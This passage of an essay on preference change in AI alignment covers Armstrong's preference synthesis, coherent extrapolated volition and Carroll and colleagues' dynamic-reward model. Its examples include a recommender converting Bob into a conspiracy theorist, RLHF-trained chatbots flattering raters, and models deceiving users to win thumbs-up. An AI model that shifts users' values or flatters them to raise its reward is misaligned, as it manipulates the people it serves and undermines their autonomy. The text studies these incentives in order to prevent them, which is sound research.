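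Updating alone works badly when someone changes her mind. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on whether Hanna wants every evening for work or wants two at home, and each week's behaviour favours one possibility by four to one. After twelve weeks of late nights, the odds on work are 4¹², or about 17 million to one. When she changes course in June, each new week moves the odds back by a factor of four, so the assistant needs another twelve weeks just to return to even. A plain statement from Hanna could speed this up, but the assistant would have to treat her words as evidence that she had wanted two evenings at home all along.

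Values that did not exist when learning began are harder still to handle. Updating multiplies the probability of each possibility by a number that depends on the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. A designer could start with a very large set of possibilities, perhaps everything a person could say in English about what matters to her. That would partly accommodate new distinctions, but it would not help with the constitutive claim, since one of those descriptions would still have to be true.

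A cleverer reply keeps θ fixed and puts the change in s. Hanna's outlook is part of the world, so the designer could include it in s and use θ to record how good various things are for her under various outlooks. This is Stigler and Becker's strategy in another notation, and formally it works. But it creates a new danger. The robot's actions change s, so it may be able to get a higher reward by changing Hanna's outlook. Russell warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He also lists the plasticity of preferences as an open problem for his approach, and asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

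### Choosing a date and stopping the clock

Suppose Hanna wants two evenings a week at home, but late calls from clients mean that the assistant can arrange this only every other week. It could also persuade her that she doesn't mind missing those evenings, and then she would be content every week. Persuading her earns the assistant more reward if the reward depends on how content she is by her current standards, but earns nothing if the reward depends throughout on the standards she held on 1 July.

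Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed a proposal along these lines in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He wanted to build one utility function that adequately represents a person's preferences at or around a particular moment. The procedure uses what he called partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Each has a weight for how strongly the person feels it. The procedure extends these comparisons to unfamiliar situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. It treats preferences about preferences as adjustments, so if Hanna wishes she were less driven, that wish lowers the weight on promotion.

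Most people have never considered most of the comparisons that such a function needs, and Armstrong saw that asking about them could create preferences where none had existed. He therefore relied on "one-step hypotheticals", short questions about imagined situations that wouldn't take the person far from her present state of mind. Without this limit, a system that both asked the questions and maximised the result would have an incentive to steer the answers.

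Armstrong regarded the finished utility function as something that designers construct, using assumptions that the facts don't force on them, rather than something already in the person's head. His proposal is therefore less exposed to the constitutive claim than the others. If Hanna's motives were unsettled in March, a synthesis can settle them by rule, as a court settles an ambiguous contract. But the procedure would then be doing what, on Taylor's account, Hanna does for herself. Armstrong anticipated that people told what they "really prefer" would tend to answer "no". He suggested involving them in the construction. He also floated the idea of having the AI subtly nudge their preferences towards the result if its designers were confident that this was safe, which is awkward for a scheme whose appeal is protection from manipulation.

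The rule about brief questions also has a drawback. Hanna's conversation in June was long, took her well away from where she started, and was with someone who had a view. A procedure that excludes lengthy persuasion would exclude that conversation, because it doesn't distinguish between a friend who helps her find the right word and a salesman who wears her down.

Somebody also has to choose the date on which the target is fixed. A function built in March would protect Hanna's late nights, while one built in July would protect her evenings at home. Armstrong considered averaging over a period, but noted that a short period gives too much weight to passing urges and a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. The mathematics doesn't settle which is better. If the developer chooses the date, the developer decides which of Hanna's preferences count. If Hanna chooses and can choose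 again, the target is fixed only between her choices, and the assistant may gain by influencing when she makes them. A review every January, on a date the assistant can't move, would reduce that problem. It would also suit people who see personal growth as part of who they are, for whom Armstrong admitted he had only partial answers. Between reviews, however, the assistant would still follow the old standards, and Carroll and colleagues have proved that optimising a person's initial preferences can itself cause lock-in.

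### What a person would want on reflection

The economist John Harsanyi wanted a standard that could correct people's mistakes without imposing somebody else's values on them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he distinguishes actual preferences, which show in what people say and choose, from informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. For example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he mistakenly believes it works better than drug A. His actual preference is for B, but a doctor who cares about his interests should follow his informed preference, which is for A.

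This is hard to dispute for facts about medicine, and much of what looks like a change of values is a change in factual beliefs. If Hanna wanted the promotion because she mistakenly believed it came with shorter hours, her assistant should serve the preference she would have without the error. Harsanyi also discounts "spurious" preferences, including those that people have talked themselves into because they seem sophisticated. Hanna's ambition may have been one of those.

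Harsanyi's treatment of drug addiction shows a case that the definition does not settle. An addict may know all the facts and still have strong reasons on both sides. Harsanyi holds that we can decide what is in the addict's interest only by finding out the addict's own considered judgement. He says the same of patients in danger of becoming addicted to painkillers, and mentions that Freud, in his last illness, refused strong ones so that he could think clearly. This leaves room for strong evaluation, since Freud's standard counts because Freud held it. Moran's point about undecided people also applies here, since there may be no informed preference to satisfy until they have made the judgement.

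In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in AI alignment, went beyond what people would want with better information. He proposed that a very powerful AI acting on behalf of all humanity should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". He included the last condition because people develop through one another, so predicting what someone would become alone in a padded cell would be misleading.

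One of Yudkowsky's examples is about self-interpretation. Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow out of hating anyone. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want Steve dead in the relevant sense, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. This is a strong case for looking past a person's current account of himself. But it assumes that Fred has a definite motive that an AI could read from the state of his mind, and whether Hanna has such a motive remains in doubt.

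Yudkowsky did not assume that reflection would lead everyone who starts from the same place to the same conclusion. He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could go several ways, "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes conflict with one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He wanted the AI to keep the options open and wait where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made. He also wanted it to be much more willing to prevent something that people would regret than to push them towards something they couldn't yet understand.

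There are good reasons to expect that reflection could lead the same person to very different values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game eventually dies out. Little in the first man's wishes points to the second's, and a different education might have led him to want something else entirely. The same can happen on a smaller scale. Hanna might talk first to her friend and come to see her long hours as avoidance, or first to an admired colleague and come to see them as devotion to a craft. Either view might then survive everything she later hears, because it would shape how she interprets it. If so, she could want either of two things on full reflection, and an AI that picked one would be making her decision for her.

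Yudkowsky's answer is to wait, which is right for such cases and fits the narrower constitutive claim that survived Moran's criticism. But it also gives up much of the fixed target. Only a procedure for working out what people want is fixed at the start, and he intended even that to be replaceable if people would want a different one. Nobody has shown how to carry out such an extrapolation. He thought that in everyday life, one person helping another shouldn't go beyond what the other would readily agree to.

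### Norms for a role instead of a model of a person

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts informed preferences as a partial solution, because they account for changes that come from learning facts or thinking harder. But people's preferences also change through drift, through deliberate effort, such as practising an art in order to appreciate it better, and through adapting to whatever is available, including in oppressive conditions. The later preferences then needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. A system that aims to satisfy a person's current preferences may be rewarded for changing them. Combining past, present and future preferences requires weights that nobody knows how to set, and it treats a person as a series of separate selves whose preferences must be balanced.

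Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fixed reward function may do for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much quality is worth in money or comfort in time. For broader systems, they propose that the target be the standards appropriate to the system's social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They describe a good general-purpose assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows for certain what its user wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and it leaves room for the user's values to grow without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

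They argue that existing training already works a little like this. When labellers compare two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness, they are mostly judging whether an answer is good of its kind, rather than reporting what they would want as users. This is a better defence of the static reward model than any claim about human nature, because what makes an explanation of a tax form clear can stay much the same while its readers change.

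How much such an assistant must know about Hanna depends on what it does. A program that only checks her expenses needs almost no information about her. Even a general assistant could follow some useful norms without understanding her motives. For example, "Ask before turning down a personal invitation" would have served her equally well in March and in June. Other parts of the role require far more knowledge of her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to recognise that a user's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it can't do that for Hanna without some view of why she asked it to protect her evenings. They say that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences.

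They also sketch a richer model to learn. In it, people assess their options under separate concepts, such as honesty or beauty, weigh those assessments against one another where they can, and then decide. Unlike a single utility function, the model can leave two options unranked. It could also treat "escape" as a separate concept once someone had added it.

The role-based approach still needs a model of the person, but the assistant uses Hanna's profile to inform its help rather than as the quantity to maximise. If the profile is wrong, the likely result is an unnecessary question or a clumsy suggestion, whereas a maximiser might have filled a whole spring with work. The hardest norm to apply is that the assistant should let her values change without manipulating them. A model in which the assistant's actions never affect what Hanna wants can't be used to check whether the assistant follows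 that norm.

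## Modelling preferences that the system itself can change

To check whether an assistant lets Hanna's values change without manipulating them, its designers need a description of how its actions affect what she wants. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, described this with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which later researchers have built on.

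### What the model contains

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a single reward function. A DR-MDP has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world, such as the contents of Hanna's calendar;
- a set A of actions open to the AI system, such as accepting an invitation, asking a question or doing nothing;
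- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which scores any step from the point of view of someone in that state.

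R_θ can score steps that happen while the person is in a state other than θ. A designer can score Hanna's March evenings by her June standards, or a June evening at home by her March standards. The same evening can therefore have two scores, and the designer has to decide which one the system should try to raise.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available reward-learning method would return for the person in that state. They don't define it as what she truly wants, because they doubt that anyone could recover a "true reward function" and suspect that there may not be one. The drawback is that R_θ also includes her moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, because current methods can't separate these from what she values.

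A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the designer can safely use it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

They measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the system never does anything. A policy influences the person if the probabilities of the possible sequences of her cognitive states θ differ from those under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences her. Neither definition requires the system to aim at influence or be aware of it. A program rewarded only for acting at random would count if its actions changed people.

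It isn't always clear what counts as inaction. For Hanna's assistant, it could mean leaving every invitation unanswered, or that Hanna has no assistant. In one example, about a news feed, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

The main example has two actions and two cognitive states. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he keeps his dislike, or regains it if the system had already converted him. He scores the actions as follows.

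| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's original standards | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's standards as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The user's original standards imply that the system should do nothing at every step, even if he has since become a conspiracy theorist. The standards he holds as a conspiracy theorist imply that it should show him conspiracy theories at every step, even if he has since gone back to his old views. No policy is best by both sets of standards, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

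One natural choice, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to score each step by the standards Bob holds at that step and add up the scores. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 on the first step, while he still dislikes them, and +100 on each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Number of steps | Doing nothing | Influencing Bob |
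| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. The best policy is to leave Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, and to convert him if it is any longer. Bob's reactions are part of the environment that the system learns to predict, so it can arrive at a policy of converting him even if nobody intended it.

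A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and argue that Bob is perhaps better off converted, since he will be delighted for nine steps out of ten if the numbers are right. But this assumes that the convert's 100 and the original Bob's 100 measure the same thing, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons between a person's past and future selves make sense. Bob also can't protect himself by reporting a stronger dislike. If he raised his penalty from 100 to 1,000, influencing him would no longer be worthwhile over ten steps, but the convert could raise his score in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

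Another of their examples shows the difficulty with adding scores more clearly. Before influence, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Afterwards, the same person scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone by 5 points both before and after. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence gets the higher total only because both options score 20 points more afterwards, which could mean that the person is happier or just that they use bigger numbers.

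### The reluctant poet

Designers could instead score every step by the standards the person held at the start. This works for Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, since the best policy is then to do nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his old views by chance, the system would convert him again. Refitting the reward model every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him asking for more of the same.

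Serving a person's initial preferences can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit and name its subject after him. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it, and each further step of that life will score −10 by his new standards. An assistant that serves his initial standards will get him to write and keep him writing. After a hundred such steps, his total score by his new standards is −1,000, and different numbers could make it arbitrarily low.

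In Derek's case, scoring by his initial standards rewards the assistant for changing him, because the life that ranks highest by his ambition also destroys that ambition. Scoring by initial standards was meant to remove the incentive to change people.

Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. He held that poetry was worth being unhappy for, which is a strong evaluation in Charles Taylor's sense. People who give something up to keep to such a standard haven't necessarily been harmed. If Derek the poet were miserable but still thought the work worthwhile, many people would want the assistant to go on encouraging him. The outcome is troubling because he no longer thinks so and the assistant still encourages him.

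### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, three of which match or closely resemble the choices already described. Each scores the same steps by a different standard.

| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | What it resembles | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
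| Final reward | The person at the end | RLHF, if each word or part of a word counts as a step | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training on long conversations; inverse reinforcement learning | Lock-in; Derek's unhappiness |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would probably have become without the system | Research proposals for recommender systems | Cannot help people improve on how they would have changed anyway; still makes Derek a poet |
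| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies with no influence are allowed | New proposal | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Most recommender systems in use; RLHF, if each reply counts as a step | Still allows quick forms of influence; makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen standard throughout | Coherent extrapolated volition; methods that correct for cognitive biases | Somebody has to choose the standard |
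| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | New proposal | Often permits only inaction |

Small decisions about feedback can determine which row a product falls into. If a chatbot's users rate every reply and the developer trains it to maximise the total over a conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward. If they rate the whole conversation when it ends, the objective resembles final reward, which gives the system more freedom to influence them. Under final reward, the system gains reward by converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob does the grading and gives 100, whereas the original Bob would have given -100.

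RLHF appears twice because the answer depends on what counts as a step. Either way, the system gains by changing the opinion of whoever rates its answers. In ordinary RLHF, the rater may be a paid labeller who never uses the product. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes harmful behaviour towards particular users in a model trained to earn their thumbs-up.

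These resemblances are loose, and they hold only if the system can identify a person's cognitive state, everyone's cognitive states change in the same way, and training covers the full range of people and situations. Otherwise, a reward model blends the judgements of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues point out that this blend amounts to a privileged reward, although nobody chose it for being good.

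Some of the more careful objectives help little in Derek's case. Natural shifts reward evaluates each step by the preferences Derek would have had if the assistant had never existed. Left alone, he would have stayed an ambitious non-poet, so every step is judged by that ambition and the assistant makes him a poet. Myopic reward has the same result, because the first step towards poetry already looks good to him. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that he returns to his old ambition and approves of all his years as a poet.

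### Long and short horizons

Since influence becomes worthwhile in Bob's case only from the third step, designers might hope to prevent it by keeping horizons short. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this approach for the simplest kind of DR-MDP, which has two cognitive states, no randomness, and an irreversible change. If a system could earn an average real-time reward per step after changing the person that exceeds, by some fixed amount, the best long-run average it could earn without changing them, then every optimal policy for a long enough horizon changes the person.

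The proof relies on the fact that getting the person to change takes a limited number of steps, so it loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain afterwards grows with every step. If the loss is C and the gain is g per step, influence yields more total reward once more than C/g steps remain after the change, however small g is. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies. If the converted Bob scored conspiracy theories at 11 instead of 100, barely more than the 10 that the original Bob gives to being left alone, influence would still yield more total reward over any horizon longer than 111 steps.

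The same reasoning covers Hanna's assistant, which can get her home on the evenings she wants only every other week. Suppose she scores a good week at 1 and a bad week at 0, for an average of a half. If it takes ten bad weeks to persuade her not to mind bad weeks, and every week after that scores 1, then persuasion gives a higher total score over any period longer than twenty weeks. The theorem applies equally to a tutor that gets a pupil to enjoy algebra, and it doesn't show that such influence is harmful.

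A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive for some other kinds. But it can also leave the later harms of influence out of the system's objective. Clickbait raises a user's reward immediately but makes them distrust the recommendations later. A system with a one-step horizon will choose clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon will take the later loss into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but a system with a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn how to make people addicted.

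Influence is sometimes optimal only for intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by one each step. Over a horizon of 5 steps, influence totals 4 and inaction totals 5. Influence has the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but at 16 steps it totals 15 against 16, and it stays behind for all longer horizons. A designer who tested this system only with horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence anyone.

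It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one expected to lead to the most watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on data from its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. This happens because the data already contain the effects of the recommender's later choices.

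### Giving every possible self a veto

The last objective in the table tries to allow good influence without anyone having to define it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every θ that the person could reach:

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for all θ in Θ.

The designer chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy does better by one θ without doing worse by another.

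This test can permit a system to influence someone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Their present self and their possible future selves as a cook and a teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, and the test doesn't favour one over the other.

Usually at least one of the reachable selves objects. Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the total by his original standards drops by 110, so only inaction passes the test. Hanna's case is similar. If her assistant asked a question in March that might lead her to see her late nights as avoidance, she might start going home, and by her ambitious standards every evening at home would be a loss. The question therefore fails the test, as would the long talk she had with her friend if she had had it with the assistant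 instead. The reachable selves also include any that the system could produce by manipulation, and those selves have a veto too.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always passes, so the test makes alignment trivial. This is slightly too strong, because the Pareto efficiency requirement rules out inaction whenever another policy that passes improves on it, as in the career example. But the test does select inaction in four of the five main examples whose results Carroll and colleagues tabulate. They accept that the test is very conservative and suggest that if none of the actions available to a system is unambiguously good, its designers should consider whether to build it.

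### The same numbers with a different story

As in the discussion of assistance games, a designer could try to keep a fixed target by treating Hanna's outlook as part of the state of the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues consider this approach for DR-MDPs. The function must assign one number to an evening that begins with Hanna in one cognitive state and ends with her in another. If it uses her state at the start of the evening, the designer has chosen real-time reward, with all its problems. If the designer doesn't specify which state it uses, the question of whose evaluation counts is still unanswered.

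They also prove that a designer who has chosen any of these objectives can rewrite the DR-MDP as an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policies, by storing the whole history in the state and giving all the reward at the end. An ordinary Markov decision process can therefore express any of these objectives, but it doesn't determine which one the designer should choose.

The mathematics of a DR-MDP can't do this either. Suppose Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. When energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

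Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Yet many people who think it would be wrong to convert Bob would think it fine to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no general objective that depends only on the states, actions, transitions and scores can be right about both, because it must treat the two cases alike.

One could object that the two descriptions are incomplete because they omit that the conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana can tell the trainer to stop. Carroll and colleagues agree that the argument depends partly on what the description leaves out, but they expect it to be very hard in practice to include everything relevant. They also note that their own model can't directly express a preference about changing. Diana can score a nudge, but she has no separate way to say that she would like to become someone who enjoys exercise, or that she objects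 to becoming one by being nagged. A reward function that scored the move from θ to θ′ could record such preferences, but its designer would still have to decide whether to use the opinion Diana holds before the change or after it.

### How much of Taylor's view fits

The model is well suited to the causal claim that putting a value into words tends to change it. Asking Hanna why she stays late is an action, and the transition rule can give the probability that it moves her to a new cognitive state. Her answer to the next question then comes from that new state, so the order of the questions matters. The model can also represent Hanna in June judging her March evenings by standards she didn't hold in March. It even captures one feature of strong evaluation, which is that a person's standards apply whether or not he currently wants what they favour. The conspiracy theories Bob would enjoy as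 a convert are still bad by his original standards.

Even here, if a reward-learning method has to ask Hanna questions to estimate R_θ, the questions may move her out of θ, and the estimate would then describe a state she has already left.

The model can only partly capture the constitutive claim that there may be no fully determinate value before Hanna articulates it. A designer could add a cognitive state called "undecided" and let a conversation move her from there to either "ambitious" or "avoiding home". Unlike a 50% probability on each motive, this doesn't imply that one of them was already true. But the undecided state still needs a reward function, with a definite score for every possible evening. A reward-learning method would produce those scores from whatever she happened to choose, and they would look as definite as the scores of someone who had made up her mind.

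The model fits the new-distinctions claim worst, because the designer specifies in advance every cognitive state Hanna could reach (the set Θ) and the reward function for each. Those functions can score only what the states and actions describe. If the states and actions record only her hours at the office, no θ can rank her productive Monday above her evasive Thursday.

Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn Θ. A developer would collect judgements from a large and varied group of people, and assume that different people can be in the same cognitive state and that these states change in the same way for everyone. This partly answers Taylor, because a distinction that is new to Hanna usually isn't new to everybody. Thousands of people have realised that they were working to avoid going home, and a system trained on enough of them might already represent the state she reaches. The method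 would fail for distinctions that nobody in the data had drawn, or if what Hanna came to understand depended on the details of her own life, so that nobody else's "avoidance" meant quite the same thing.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows the list of states, Θ, and the transitions between them perfectly. They note that this assumption strengthens their negative result, because even a designer with perfect knowledge must still decide whose evaluation counts. If Taylor is right, a designer could not have that knowledge and would have to choose among Hanna's possible selves without being able to list them.

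### Extensions and replies since 2025

Some later work examines how users can protect themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open something but stops on impulse. For example, a man wants calm music at work, but he is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract him and keep him listening longer. The platform maximises listening time. If he plays ten songs at a time when he accepts the singer's music and four when he accepts calm music, calm music becomes the better choice for the platform only when he accepts the singer's songs less than 40% of the time.

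Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only if he looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that users who look further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the algorithm steers the others towards its own objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can make this horizon much shorter. However, the user's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the analysis covers people whose behaviour misrepresents what they want, not people who are changing their minds.

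Carroll and colleagues expected their model to extend easily from one person to a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies the social case, looking at how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the shape of social networks and differences between people. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) discusses whether an AI companion should serve its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit, which is again a choice between present and future selves.

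Before applying any of the eight objectives, a developer has to know that a change has happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements vary over time. If the variation is random, the developer should use training methods that tolerate noise, but if it reflects a legitimate change, it may be better to give the judgements different weights. A developer who confused the two would average away Hanna's requests in June as an error, or treat a single bad week as a new set of values. A DR-MDP doesn't help with this, because it assumes the person's current θ is known.

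Kanwal and Tran extend Carroll and colleagues' model most directly, dividing θ into four layers: short-term wants, goals, identity and abstract values. Hanna's wish to go home tonight, her aim of getting promoted and her idea of herself as an ambitious person could then change separately and conflict. They also give beliefs their own variable. If the assistant told Hanna, falsely, that the promotion came with shorter hours, the original θ would mix the effect on her beliefs with any effect on her values, whereas the extended model can separate them. A further variable describes how the system presents information and asks questions, so that designers can distinguish the effects of the system's actions from those of its interface design.

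This proposal is a sketch with no experiments, and it does not specify how to represent the layers. The system is to maximise an estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being" over the whole period. This quantity combines objective flourishing with the satisfaction of preferences, and nobody can observe it directly. Carroll and colleagues had tried to do without such a quantity. Kanwal and Tran add constraints on how far and in what ways the system may change a person while maximising that estimate, and they acknowledge that the choice of constraints depends on judgements about which changes count as improvements.

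## Telling legitimate value change from manipulation

People's values change as they grow up, emigrate, fall ill and argue with friends, and few of us would want a machine to prevent that. An assistant that someone consults every day will also influence their values, whether or not its designers intend it to. Kanwal and Tran regard this influence as natural and expected. If they are right, designers can't simply forbid it and need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. The cases of Bob and Diana suggest that scores and transitions alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, so we have to look at how a change happens.

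Philosophers have approached the problem through decisions that people make for themselves. How should someone choose when the choice will alter what they want?

### Choosing a life you can't yet judge

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula gives you a single chance to become a vampire, with only a few moments to decide. A friend who accepted is delighted with his new life, but he tells you that nobody can understand its value without becoming a vampire. His word is also poor evidence, because vampires have a reputation for manipulation and the bite may have changed what he wants.

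Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, in a way no description could, and also changes what they care about most or how they define themselves. Having a child, emigrating and joining the military can all do this.

People usually make big decisions by picturing each possible life, estimating how good and how likely it is, and picking the best prospect. A woman who wants to decide whether to have a child based on what parenthood would be like for her can't do this, because she can't estimate how good being a parent would be. Other parents can tell her only what it was like for them. She also can't assume that she would judge that life by her present standards. The problem arises only if her decision depends on what the experience would be like, so a couple who wanted a child purely to secure an heir wouldn't face it.

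*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that the ignorance is a matter of degree. New experiences resemble old ones, so people often know enough to estimate how desirable they would find something. Someone who helped bring up a younger brother knows a little about parenthood. This seems right, but it doesn't address the other half of Paul's problem. Even if the woman knew for certain that she would love being a parent, she still wouldn't know whether to decide by the standards she would have as a parent.

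Designers who rely on consent run into the same problem. Before a deep change, users can't fully know what they are agreeing to, and afterwards their approval is open to the same doubt as the vampire's. There may not even be a specific moment to ask for their consent, since many transformative experiences build up gradually (*Expanding transformative experience*, 2019).

### Weighing earlier selves against later ones

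The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes up the question of whose standards to use. He treats a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. Whichever self faces the decision acts for the group. It relies on its own beliefs about the facts, but it scores each option by a weighted average of what the past, present and future selves think of it:

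U(option) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃, where the weights α add up to 1.

One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between training for the police and a job as a conservation officer. The conformity of police work has little appeal for her, but she has read that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace, so she will probably come to love it if she joins.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
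| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the future self has weight α and the other two selves share the rest, the police job scores 2(1 − α) + 18α, or 2 + 16α, and the conservation job scores 6. With equal weights of a third, the police job scores about 7.3, so Aneri should join. If she lowers the future self's weight to a fifth, the police job scores 5.2, so she should not. The choice reverses when that weight is a quarter, though neither job has changed.

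Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves with closer ties to the present self, such as a past self who made sacrifices for it, a self who shares many of its memories, or one with similar values. If similar values didn't count, someone who could either slightly reduce the oppression in their society or learn to approve of it might score higher by learning to approve. Giving weight to similar values would also partly protect Bob, because his enthusiasm as a convert is so far from what he thinks now. But this also penalizes every large change in values, including those that people are later grateful for.

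What the rule recommends can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person scores adopting a child called Sophie at 2 and not adopting her at 1. Pettigrew then splits adoption into two outcomes, one where Sophie is an introvert and another where she is an extrovert, and lets the person's utilities shift as evidence comes in about which she is. With equal weights, adoption now scores 0. Pettigrew believes he can answer this difficulty, but anyone who built the rule into an AI system would have to choose a level of detail, and that choice might determine the decision.

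Pettigrew also warns that a late reversal may not be a change of values. Bill, a lifelong atheist who took pride in facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, spent a weekend returning to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, came to believe in God, and was in a car accident on the way home. She wants a priest too. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still holds his old values and is giving way to temptation, while Brenda's values have changed. Because they make the same request, we can tell the two cases apart only by knowing what led up to it.

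### Working towards a value

Paul's vampire has to change all at once, but the American philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who acquire a new value gradually. An aspirant has an inkling that something is worth caring about and acts on it, knowing that they don't yet see why. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons proleptic, because they anticipate a value the person hasn't fully acquired. Someone might try to appreciate fine cooking or become brave in this way.

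Nora Ammann, a researcher who has applied Callard's idea to AI, gives the example of Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert. His friend loves jazz, and Daniel suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. This is difficult at first, but he comes to love jazz too.

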